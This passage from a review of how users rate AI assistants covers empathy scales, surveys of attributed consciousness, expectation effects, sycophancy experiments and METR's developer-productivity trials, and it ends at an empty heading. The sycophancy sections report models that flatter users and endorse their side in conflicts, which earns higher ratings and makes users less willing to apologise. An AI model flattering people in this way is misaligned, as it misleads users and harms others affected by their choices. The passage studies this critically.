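People can also infer understanding from very little evidence. *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of empathy in longer conversations with AI, describes a participant whose agent added a disclaimer that its examples were simplified and left out some edge cases. The participant took this as a sign that the agent was considering the request from several perspectives and not just "going through the motion". Assistants add disclaimers like this to all sorts of answers, so it was a weak sign that the agent was paying attention to this particular request.

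### Emotions

The other six PETS items form a subscale called emotional responsiveness. They include "The system considered my mental state", "The system sympathized with me" and "The system expressed emotions". The last item is about what the system displays, and an assistant can write "I'm so sorry to hear that" without identifying what the user feels.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a two-week study of a companion agent, used a more demanding item: "The companion accurately anticipated how I would feel after our conversations." Researchers could check these ratings by comparing the agent's predictions with the feelings users later report.

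*PAIR* (2026) made a similar comparison with an agent that estimated users' emotions as numbers. Participants rated its understanding 5.45 out of 7 on average, but their ratings had little relation to the accuracy of the estimates, which they never saw. They could judge only the conversation, and they described feeling understood when the agent asked about their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice, which an agent can do even if it misjudges the emotion.

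The interface can also change these ratings. In an experiment reported in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. One group saw only the chatbot's advice. Two other groups first saw, for five seconds, a panel showing the chatbot's supposed "thinking", which expressed an intention either to be empathetic or to rely on expert knowledge. The researchers used the same prompt to generate everyone's advice.

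The chatbot scored 49 on emotional responsiveness with the empathetic panel, 39 with the expert panel and 35 with no panel. It scored highest on understanding and trust with the expert panel, at 72, compared with 62 with no panel. A sentence or two about the chatbot's intentions was enough to change how understanding it seemed. The result also supports scoring the two subscales separately, because a combined empathy score would have hidden the difference between the panels.

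### One item about emotional awareness

In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) had 40 people talk to a Meta research chatbot for 10 to 20 minutes and then answer 14 questions on five-point scales. One question was about the chatbot's "emotional awareness", and others were about qualities such as engagingness and factual accuracy. Only half the participants saw a simple abstract face on the screen.

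| Quality | Average without face | Average with face | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional awareness | 2.5 | 3.5 | well below 0.01 |
| Engagingness | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.05 |
| Intelligence | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.36 |

Participants rated the assistant's emotional awareness a full point higher when it had a face, although the language model was the same. Most didn't think the face had affected them. One said, "I didn't really notice it, but I like it."

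The extra point is hard to interpret. The paper gives only the label "emotional awareness" and not the wording of the question, so participants may have been rating whether the chatbot noticed their feelings, responded kindly or seemed to have feelings itself. People may also have talked more about their feelings to a chatbot with a face, which would have given it more chances to respond to them. Separate questions about noticing and expressing emotions would have helped clarify what participants were rating, and comparing the transcripts would have helped show whether the face changed the conversations.

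### The Godspeed questionnaire

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, of robots, introduced the Godspeed questionnaire for people who build robots. Researchers now use it for chatbots as well. Raters place the robot on a five-point scale between two opposite words. The perceived-intelligence subscale has five pairs:

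- incompetent – competent
- ignorant – knowledgeable
- irresponsible – responsible
- unintelligent – intelligent
- foolish – sensible

A high score means the robot seemed capable and sensible. It doesn't show that the robot seemed to notice anything about the rater, because none of the pairs is about that.

The unconscious–conscious pair belongs to a different subscale, anthropomorphism, which is about how humanlike the robot seems. The other pairs in that subscale are fake–natural, machinelike–humanlike, artificial–lifelike and moving rigidly–moving elegantly. Someone who is sure a robot is unconscious can still give it a high anthropomorphism score, since a 1 for consciousness and a 5 for everything else average 4.2. A rating on the unconscious–conscious pair alone is also ambiguous, because "conscious" can mean awake, alert to one's surroundings or capable of experience.

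Bartneck and colleagues reported good reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.75 for perceived intelligence and 0.85 for anthropomorphism. But according to a checklist on the HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) page, which experts reviewed, their paper reported no test of validity or of whether the items group as intended. Bartneck and colleagues do argue that the questionnaires have content validity, largely because the items came from studies carried out by experts.

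Ho and MacDorman raised the concern that Godspeed scores may mix the intended concept with interpersonal warmth. Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, reply that Ho and MacDorman tested the questionnaire on video clips of robots and animated characters, not on the physical robots it was meant for. If that reply is sound, it also counts against using Godspeed to rate a chat assistant. Weiss and Bartneck also cite a study in which Godspeed's anthropomorphism subscale and two other scales appeared to measure the same concept. This is some evidence of validity, but all three could be measuring warmth.

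The first two pairs in the perceived-safety subscale, anxious–relaxed and agitated–calm, end with the calm word, but the third, quiescent–surprised, starts with it. *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which changed "robot" to "agent" in the questions, reported an initial alpha of −0.27 for this subscale because the third pair ran in the wrong direction. Reversing that pair fixed the alpha, but the researchers dropped the subscale because they thought the items were a poor fit for safety.

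*Empathic Prompting* (2025), a chatbot study, left out ratings of anthropomorphism and animacy (how alive the robot seems) as less relevant to an AI without a body. That makes sense for a question about elegant movement, but the omission also removed the only question about consciousness.

Bartneck and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare versions of a robot and advise against treating the scores as absolute values. They expect people's answers to change as robots become more familiar.

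### Experience and agency

In 2007, Gray, Gray and Wegner proposed that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity for reasoning and planning) and experience (the capacity for sensations and emotions). Their evidence came from factor analysis of people's ratings of many mental states, according to *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025).

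Colombatto and colleagues found a similar division when they asked 410 US adults about ChatGPT in July and August 2024. Participants rated how capable it was of 20 mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten were states such as planning, memory and reasoning, which the researchers call intelligence instead of agency. The other ten were experiences such as fear, guilt and pleasure. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Combining the two into a single "mind" score would give about 36 and hide the difference between them.

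The same people also rated whether ChatGPT was conscious. Their answers were related to both dimensions, but more strongly to experience, so a high score for perceived intelligence is a poor substitute for asking about consciousness.

### Surveys of attributed consciousness

In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 people in the US to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Two-thirds picked 2 or higher. In its summary of the resulting 2024 paper, the University of Waterloo announced that these respondents considered ChatGPT and similar tools conscious to some degree. Live Science ran a stronger headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

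Colombatto and colleagues repeated the question in their 2024 survey. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They defined subjective experience for respondents as perceiving and feeling things, such as sounds or pain, from a single point of view, and asked some of them how likely it was that AI systems already had it. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) asked 123 people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness.

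| Survey | Respondents | Share above the lowest answer | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2023 data | 300 people in the US | 67% | 25.6 out of 100 | – |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 2024 data | 410 US adults | 57% | 21.5 out of 100 | 6 out of 100 |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | 825 US adults | – | 16% probability | 5% probability |
| Dreksler and colleagues, researchers | 582 AI researchers | – | 12% probability | 1% probability |
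| *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | 123 people | 91% | – | – |

The medians suggest much weaker belief in AI consciousness than the headlines do. In the 2024 repeat, a majority attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but half of the sample picked 6 or lower. A person who picks 3 may think that ChatGPT is very slightly conscious, or may be almost certain that it isn't conscious. The second reading fits well with the 5% median among the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey. Most people seem to think that current AI is probably not conscious but don't rule it out, while a minority who give much higher answers raise the averages.

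The 91% comes from a question about what AI *could* experience, and someone can think this likely without thinking that any current system is conscious. The scale was also coarser, with only five points, so a person who thought the chance was 2% had to choose between "completely unlikely" and the next point.

*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people may say a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The paper distinguishes direct attributions, such as "ChatGPT is conscious", from indirect ones, such as "it cares". Surveys record direct attributions and usually treat them as beliefs.

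The evidence on frequent use is mixed. In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. In the 2024 survey, consciousness ratings were not clearly related to use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they rose with use of companion apps such as Replika, by about 4.5 points for each step on an eight-step scale of frequency from never to more than once a day. Using a companion app may make AI seem more conscious, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to use one. Neither survey can separate these explanations, because people answered each one only once.

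### What the ratings are evidence of

None of these surveys can establish whether ChatGPT is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* separates that question from whether people ascribe consciousness to a system, and on what basis. The features that persuade people a system is conscious need not be the ones that matter in a theory of consciousness. The paper describes an earlier survey in which emotional expression and apparent self-reflection made a model's text seem more conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same feature raised some respondents' ratings and lowered others'.

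Some of the variation in these ratings comes from the person rating. Psychologists have a questionnaire that measures the general tendency to see minds in things. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used it, with items such as "To what extent does the average mountain have free will?" If one assistant's users score higher on this questionnaire than another's, the first assistant may be rated as more conscious even if the two behave identically.

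The setting also affects ratings. Weiss and Bartneck report that people rated the same model of robot as more intelligent when it played a doctor than when it played a patient, and a product description can also change how intelligent a system seems. In another study they review, people who had dealt with the robot before rated it as less intelligent than newcomers did.

All this makes the ratings poor measures of what an assistant notices, understands or feels. But there is a good case for collecting them, because people act on their perceptions, correct or not. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people who attribute experience to an AI that has none could form misplaced attachments, and that overlooking real experience would also carry risks. Users of a companion app may largely want to feel understood, so a rating of that feeling measures something they care about.

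Colombatto and colleagues directly tested the link between how aware people think an assistant is and how much they rely on it. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' own answers. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time.

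People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its answer more often, while those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. Those who considered it more conscious said they generally trusted it more, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Consciousness ratings may therefore be a better guide to how much people say they trust an assistant than to whether they follow its advice, at least on factual questions. The researchers suggest that perceived emotion could matter more when people want advice about relationships or mental health.

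The accuracy of the advice had no detectable effect on how intelligent people thought ChatGPT was, even among those who rated it after the task. They got no feedback on whether the advice was right, and users of real assistants often get none either. Developers have good reason to track perceived intelligence alongside accuracy, because if an update makes an assistant seem more intelligent without making it more accurate, users may accept more of its wrong answers.

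## Experiments on what changes a rating besides the quality of the help

Researchers can test whether ratings depend only on the quality of the help by keeping that quality the same and changing something else, such as what people hear about the assistant beforehand, who asks for the rating, or whether the assistant takes the user's side. If average ratings then differ, they depend on more than the quality of the help.

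### Describing a model as better or worse than it is

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) often told people they would be using one model and gave them another. The researchers used three GPT models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5) and three Claude models (Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4). Each of the 162 participants saw a landing page with a model's name, its release year, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people (the "matched" group), the page described the model they got. Another 54 (the "oversold" group) saw a page for a stronger model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The last 54 (the "undersold" group) saw a page for a weaker model from the same family.

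Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results. Participants rated the model before and after the tasks, using questions from UTAUT about usefulness and ease of use and the perceived-intelligence items from the Godspeed questionnaire. These are the ratings before use:

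| Group | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both measures. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from the undersold group, which was well below the matched group, while the oversold group was barely above it.

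In one part of the paper, the first questionnaires come before the landing page, which would mean the page could not have affected the answers. The page comes first in the rest of the paper, so this is probably a mistake in the write-up.

After the tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen, the oversold group's had fallen and the matched group's had fallen slightly. Morabito and colleagues' main claim is that the gap narrowed without closing, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper charts how much each group's ratings changed, but it doesn't state the averages after use or test whether the remaining difference is significant. Ratings fell further the more the page had oversold the model, but that would also happen if the page's influence had disappeared completely, because the people who started highest would have had the furthest to fall.

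The design does support the claim in one respect, because two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest model in their family, while two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. If the oversold group still gave higher ratings at the end, it did so despite having worse models on average.

The researchers also looked at what went along with a change in someone's ratings. In this table, 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

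| Measure | Relation to change in usefulness rating | Relation to change in perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The landing page had no reliable effect on the quality of the work, since neither figure for quality differs reliably from zero. The quality scores were still meaningful, because stronger models produced better work.

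The contrast in the table may partly reflect how the study measured each factor. GPT-5's scores correlated at only 0.30 with the average of three human raters, who agreed with each other no better than that. Scores this noisy make any real relation look weaker, so good work may have affected ratings without the study detecting it. The other two measures, like the ratings, are the participants' own judgements. Saying that the model exceeded your expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. Morabito and colleagues reply that participants answered the two sets of questions at different times and on different scales, and that the confidence questions were about the user. But those questions were about succeeding "using the chatbot", so they aren't fully separate from opinions of it.

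The participants were paid American crowdworkers with little at stake, and they used the model in a single session. People who use an assistant at work for months have more chances to correct a first impression. However, the page affected frequent chatbot users in the study no less than it affected other participants.

The page also changed how people behaved on the acronym task. The oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and submitted acronyms closer to the model's wording. A developer who treats the number of messages as implicit feedback would therefore see a difference that came partly from the advertising.

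### How expectations enter a rating

Marketing researchers have long studied how expectations affect satisfaction through expectation-disconfirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in 1980. In this theory, customers compare a product with the quality they expected, and their satisfaction rises if it seems better and falls if it seems worse. In Oliver's model, the expectation also affects satisfaction directly by setting the level from which it rises or falls.

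A simplified formula shows why high expectations can push a rating either way:

satisfaction = E + b·(P − E)

Here E is what the person expected, P is how good the help seemed, and b is how strongly the experience corrects the expectation. Suppose two people both think the help was worth 3 out of 5, but one expected 4 and the other expected 2. If b is 0.5, their ratings are 3.5 and 2.5, so the person who expected more is happier. If b is 1, both give 3. If b is 1.5, the ratings are 2.5 and 3.5, so the person who expected more is less happy.

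Morabito and colleagues interpret the theory as predicting that use will close the gap between the groups, which is the case where b is 1. A remaining gap is consistent with Oliver's model, because expectations have their own effect in it.

The wording of the question also matters. After each task, participants chose whether the model had fallen short of their expectations (1), met them (2) or exceeded them (3). On the acronym task, the undersold group averaged 2.37 and the oversold group 2.06. The groups did not differ reliably on the other two tasks. Promising less could raise a company's score on "Did the assistant meet your expectations?", but if Morabito and colleagues are right about the gap that remains, it could lower the score on "How useful was it?"

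### Do leaderboards measure expectations?

Morabito and colleagues also say that user evaluations, including the votes behind public leaderboards, "measure expectation management at least as much as the model itself". The experiment doesn't support this for leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, shows people two answers to their own request and names the models only after they vote. Voters who don't know which model wrote an answer can't favour it because of a launch announcement.

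Voters may sometimes recognise a model by its style, as Morabito and colleagues point out, and then their expectations could affect the vote. The study didn't test this, because each participant used one model under a name and never chose between two. Supporting the claim "at least as much" would also require comparing how much the description and the real model each affected ratings after use, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

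The argument is much stronger for ratings of named products. Everyone who answered the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey knew whether they were rating ChatGPT or Llama, so the averages include whatever effect each product's reputation had. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity or asking people what they expect before they start. Expectations matter less in a company's own A/B test because both groups see the same product name and advertising. The comparison stays fair as long as nobody announces the new version to only one group.

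### Politeness to the assistant that asks

People soften criticism when they give it face to face, and they may do something similar when a computer asks them to rate it. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people do a task with a text-based computer and then answer questions about how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on another, identical computer, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher than the other two groups did. A second experiment, using a computer that spoke, had the same result.

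Reeves and Nass (1996) explain results like this by a rule people follow with each other, which is to be polite when the person asking a question is also its subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the wider theory, known as "computers are social actors", as the idea that people tend to apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there.

Later studies found limits to this. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people worked harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they thought was human than on a computer. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, also challenge the idea that people treat humans and computers alike. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for technology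 that is still new to people.

None of these experiments used an assistant built on a language model, so they don't settle whether people are polite to one when they rate it. People may be less polite now that they have had several years to get used to chatbots. But chatbots hold conversations, which desktop computers never did, and many users thank them.

Until someone runs the experiment, it would be sensible not to let an assistant collect its own ratings. If the assistant writes "Did I help you today?", users are like the people who answered on the computer they were judging. Filling in a plain form from the company, shown outside the conversation, is more like answering on the second computer or on paper. A company could easily measure the effect by having the assistant ask a random half of its users for a rating and giving the other half the form.

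Politeness would do little to distort a comparison between two versions if it raised both scores equally. It would be a bigger problem if people were more polite to the friendlier version.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on advice about personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what "they" had done.

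In the third experiment, 800 people chatted with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other version disapproved. This table shows how the sycophantic group's answers differed, in points on seven-point scales:

| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 |
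| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 |

The two experiments with imagined dilemmas showed the same pattern, with larger effects in the last two rows. Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75% of the participants given disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given approving advice.

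In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been at fault, so the approving model may sometimes have been right. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence that people can prefer the worse answer. In those, the approving reply contradicted the judgement of nearly everyone who had read the story, but participants still rated it 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 in the other.

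The experiments can't show whether approval raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, included a neutral model that laid out several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing. In one of their studies, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this model or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic model's approval raised its ratings above the neutral model's for emotional support, for recognising people's strengths and for making them feel certain about what to do. The two models scored about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

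A longer study suggests that the effect isn't just due to novelty. Over three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or were in a control group that used no AI. Throughout the study, people who talked to the sycophantic model felt better afterward, found the conversations more helpful and felt more understood than those who talked to the other models. Their sense of being understood also grew over time.

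By the end of the experiment, users of the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The sycophantic model caused this harm but got better ratings, so ratings of the assistant would not reveal it.

In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people blamed the other person no more, and were no worse at seeing the other side, after a single conversation with the sycophantic model than after one with the neutral model. Part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have arisen because the disapproving model pushed people towards apologising, which a neutral model would not have done.

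### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), 438 participants each talked through a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary one with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about why people choose AI that agrees with them.

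The ordinary chatbot produced much the same results as the validating one. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that commercial models endorsed users' actions at a high rate.

Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size, so it is hard to know how much less people would enjoy a more challenging chatbot. The learning result is also self-reported, and Lee notes that the experiment didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision. Still, participants rated the validating chatbot higher on enjoyment and the challenging one higher on learning, so a developer who asked only one of these questions would choose a chatbot based on which question it was.

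Adding a question about objectivity often doesn't expose a sycophantic assistant, because people seem to take agreement with their own view as a sign of fairness. Cheng and colleagues' participants frequently described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

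When people can compare assistants, some prefer one that is less agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to all three of their models, without labels, and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic model, more than the third expected by chance, and the rest chose one of the other two. People who chose the sycophantic model tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

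Sycophancy may also lose its appeal when people can detect it. In *Flattering to Deceive*, one group answered factual questions with the help of a deliberately sycophantic version of ChatGPT, and another group used the standard version. The first group reported less trust in its assistant and was less likely to keep using it. Users have a reason to object to being agreed with when they can check the answer, as they can for a factual question but not for a quarrel with a friend.

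### Length, confidence and friendliness

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues had people judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. In *Style over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

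A confident tone has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), had models write answers of varying assertiveness, and found that assertiveness distorted annotators' judgments of how many factual errors the answers contained. This is worse than a preference for confident prose, because the annotators were supposed to be judging facts. Nadia would probably have been more suspicious of the wrong figure if the assistant had hedged.

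Most of the judgements in these studies came from people who hadn't asked the question themselves. A user in a hurry may well prefer a short reply. Evaluators can reduce the effect of length on ratings by comparing answers of similar length, although a long answer sometimes deserves its higher score because it contains more.

The evidence on friendliness is less consistent. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 30 people tried customer-service chatbots and rated the one that responded to their emotions as more competent and trustworthy, though it solved no more of their problems. In *The influence of persona and conversational task on social interactions* (2024), people gave an animated character run by a language model an average of 58 for sympathy when it had an extraverted personality and 41 when it had an introverted one, but they didn't feel significantly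 closer to the extraverted version.

Cheng and colleagues tested tone in a much larger group. In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, 804 people read replies that were either warm and humanlike or neutral and machinelike, and that either approved or disapproved. Approval affected how people rated the quality of the reply and whether they would come back, but the warm tone made no detectable difference to either. These participants only read a reply, and a friendly manner might matter more in a conversation. Still, the result suggests that warmth and agreement should not be treated as the same thing.

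Who people thought had written a reply affected their ratings more than its tone did. In another of the experiments, 801 people read replies that all came from an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written theirs. Those people rated the quality 0.64 points higher and the writer's integrity more than a point higher. What people were told about the source did not change how strongly an approving reply convinced them that they were in the right.

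### Should expectations and warmth count?

Arguably, none of this is a fault in the ratings. The ISO definition of satisfaction includes expectations, and the way an assistant treats people is part of their experience of it. A customer who paid for a brilliant assistant and got a mediocre one has good reason to be dissatisfied, and a low rating accurately reflects that.

The argument for warmth is even stronger. Someone who writes to an assistant after a terrible day may want comfort more than advice, and Lee points out that a chatbot that starts by disagreeing could be accurate but cruel. The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study who felt understood also felt better afterwards, so the assistant helped them if that was what they wanted.

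This reply doesn't help anyone who uses the score to decide which model is more capable, because a landing page can change the rating without changing the model. Users' expectations also come mostly from marketing, so a team trying to improve the assistant learns little from rating changes caused by an advertisement.

Ratings can also miss the harm sycophancy does, because that harm may fall on someone who never gives a rating, such as the friend who doesn't get an apology. The psychologist Anat Perry, quoted by TechCentral.ie on Cheng and colleagues' findings, argues that relationships deepen and people develop morally through criticism and misunderstandings. On that view, a user can be right to feel comforted by a conversation and still be worse off for it.

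In Cheng and colleagues' tone experiment, people rated the disapproving reply lower whether or not it was warm. This suggests that building an assistant that disagrees kindly won't prevent lower ratings, though it may be worth doing for its own sake.

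## Experiments that compare what users say with what they achieve

Morabito and colleagues' landing page changed people's ratings without reliably changing the quality of their work. In other studies, the help itself varied, and researchers recorded both what people said about it and how well they did. Measures of performance can include the time a task took, the number of problems a person caught, or how closely an answer matched an expert's.

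### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

The best-known comparison is a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

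The developers completed 246 tasks. After adjusting for difficulty, Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers reported the measured times themselves, so the times are not fully independent of them. But they reported the time for one task they had just done, and usually recorded their screens as they worked. Estimating the effect of AI was harder, because they had to compare each task with a version of it that they never did. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they were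 wrong about how AI changed the time.

The developers may still have had good reason to like the tools. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might prefer 119 minutes of easier work to 100 minutes of harder work. A satisfaction rating might have reflected that benefit accurately, but it would have been a poor measure of speed.

### METR's later results

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer ones, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates:

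| Developers | Period | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but neither rules out zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the new data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than estimated.

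One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone AI. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same piece of code run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, this design can't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

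People's own estimates are now much higher than in 2025. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI but hardly matters to the project. METR (2026) also estimated from transcripts that a coding agent made seven of its staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used it for, but treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit for a similar reason.

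The survey didn't measure anyone's output, so it can't show whether people still overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR (2025) considered the finding that people estimate poorly more robust than the slowdown. That seems right, since the gap between people's estimates and the measured effect was about twice the size of the slowdown. But the finding about estimates comes from 16 people using tools that are now old, and METR knows of no other study that has surveyed people about an effect and also measured it in a field experiment with the same people.

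### Wrong answers that looked right

In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) had programmers use the coding assistant GitHub Copilot to check whether a medical-records program met privacy requirements from a US health law. The researchers recruited 49 people and kept 34 conversations after removing low-quality responses. Participants rated how much they agreed with Copilot's verdict on each requirement, its reasoning and the place in the code it pointed to. Two experts had worked out the right answers.

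| What participants judged | Average agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.27 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning | 3.31 | 0.52 |
| Place in the code | 3.34 | 0.20 |

A rating of 3 meant "agree", so participants accepted most of what the assistant told them. They agreed most with the part it got wrong most often. In one case, the requirement was about creating passwords, but the assistant pointed to code for resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed.

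The match scores are rough. The score for reasoning compares the wording of two texts, so a sound explanation in different words scores lower. The other two are F1 scores, which combine how many of the assistant's answers were right (precision) with how many of the right answers it found (recall). For the place in the code, the researchers report a precision of 0.151, a recall of 0.142 and an F1 score of 0.203. These figures are inconsistent, because an F1 score can't exceed the average of precision and recall. But all three are very low, so the conclusion that participants agreed with many wrong answers still holds.

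The researchers' second conclusion, that being right did not predict satisfaction, is weaker. They applied the PARADISE method to 32 conversations, starting with 21 possible predictors and discarding the least significant one at each step until three remained. Satisfaction was lower when replies were longer and when the assistant supplied information in more turns, and higher when the assistant took the initiative. Task success was the last predictor discarded (p = 0.134). With so few conversations, the method could easily have discarded a predictor that was really related to satisfaction. It is also unclear what "task success" measured. It averaged 0.95, far above the match with the experts, and reached 1.80, although the kappa statistic that PARADISE uses can't exceed 1.

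The finding on length contrasts with the studies in which longer explanations made people more confident. These programmers had to read the replies to complete a task, which may have made them less patient.

In 2022, before ChatGPT became widespread, Mina Lee and colleagues introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating language models while people use them. Participants worked with four models on five kinds of task, including crosswords and summaries, and their own judgements sometimes differed from third-party assessments. Who judges better depends on what is being judged, since experts can tell whether code meets a privacy rule, but only the user knows whether a summary was what they needed.

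### Rating each scene and rating the whole session

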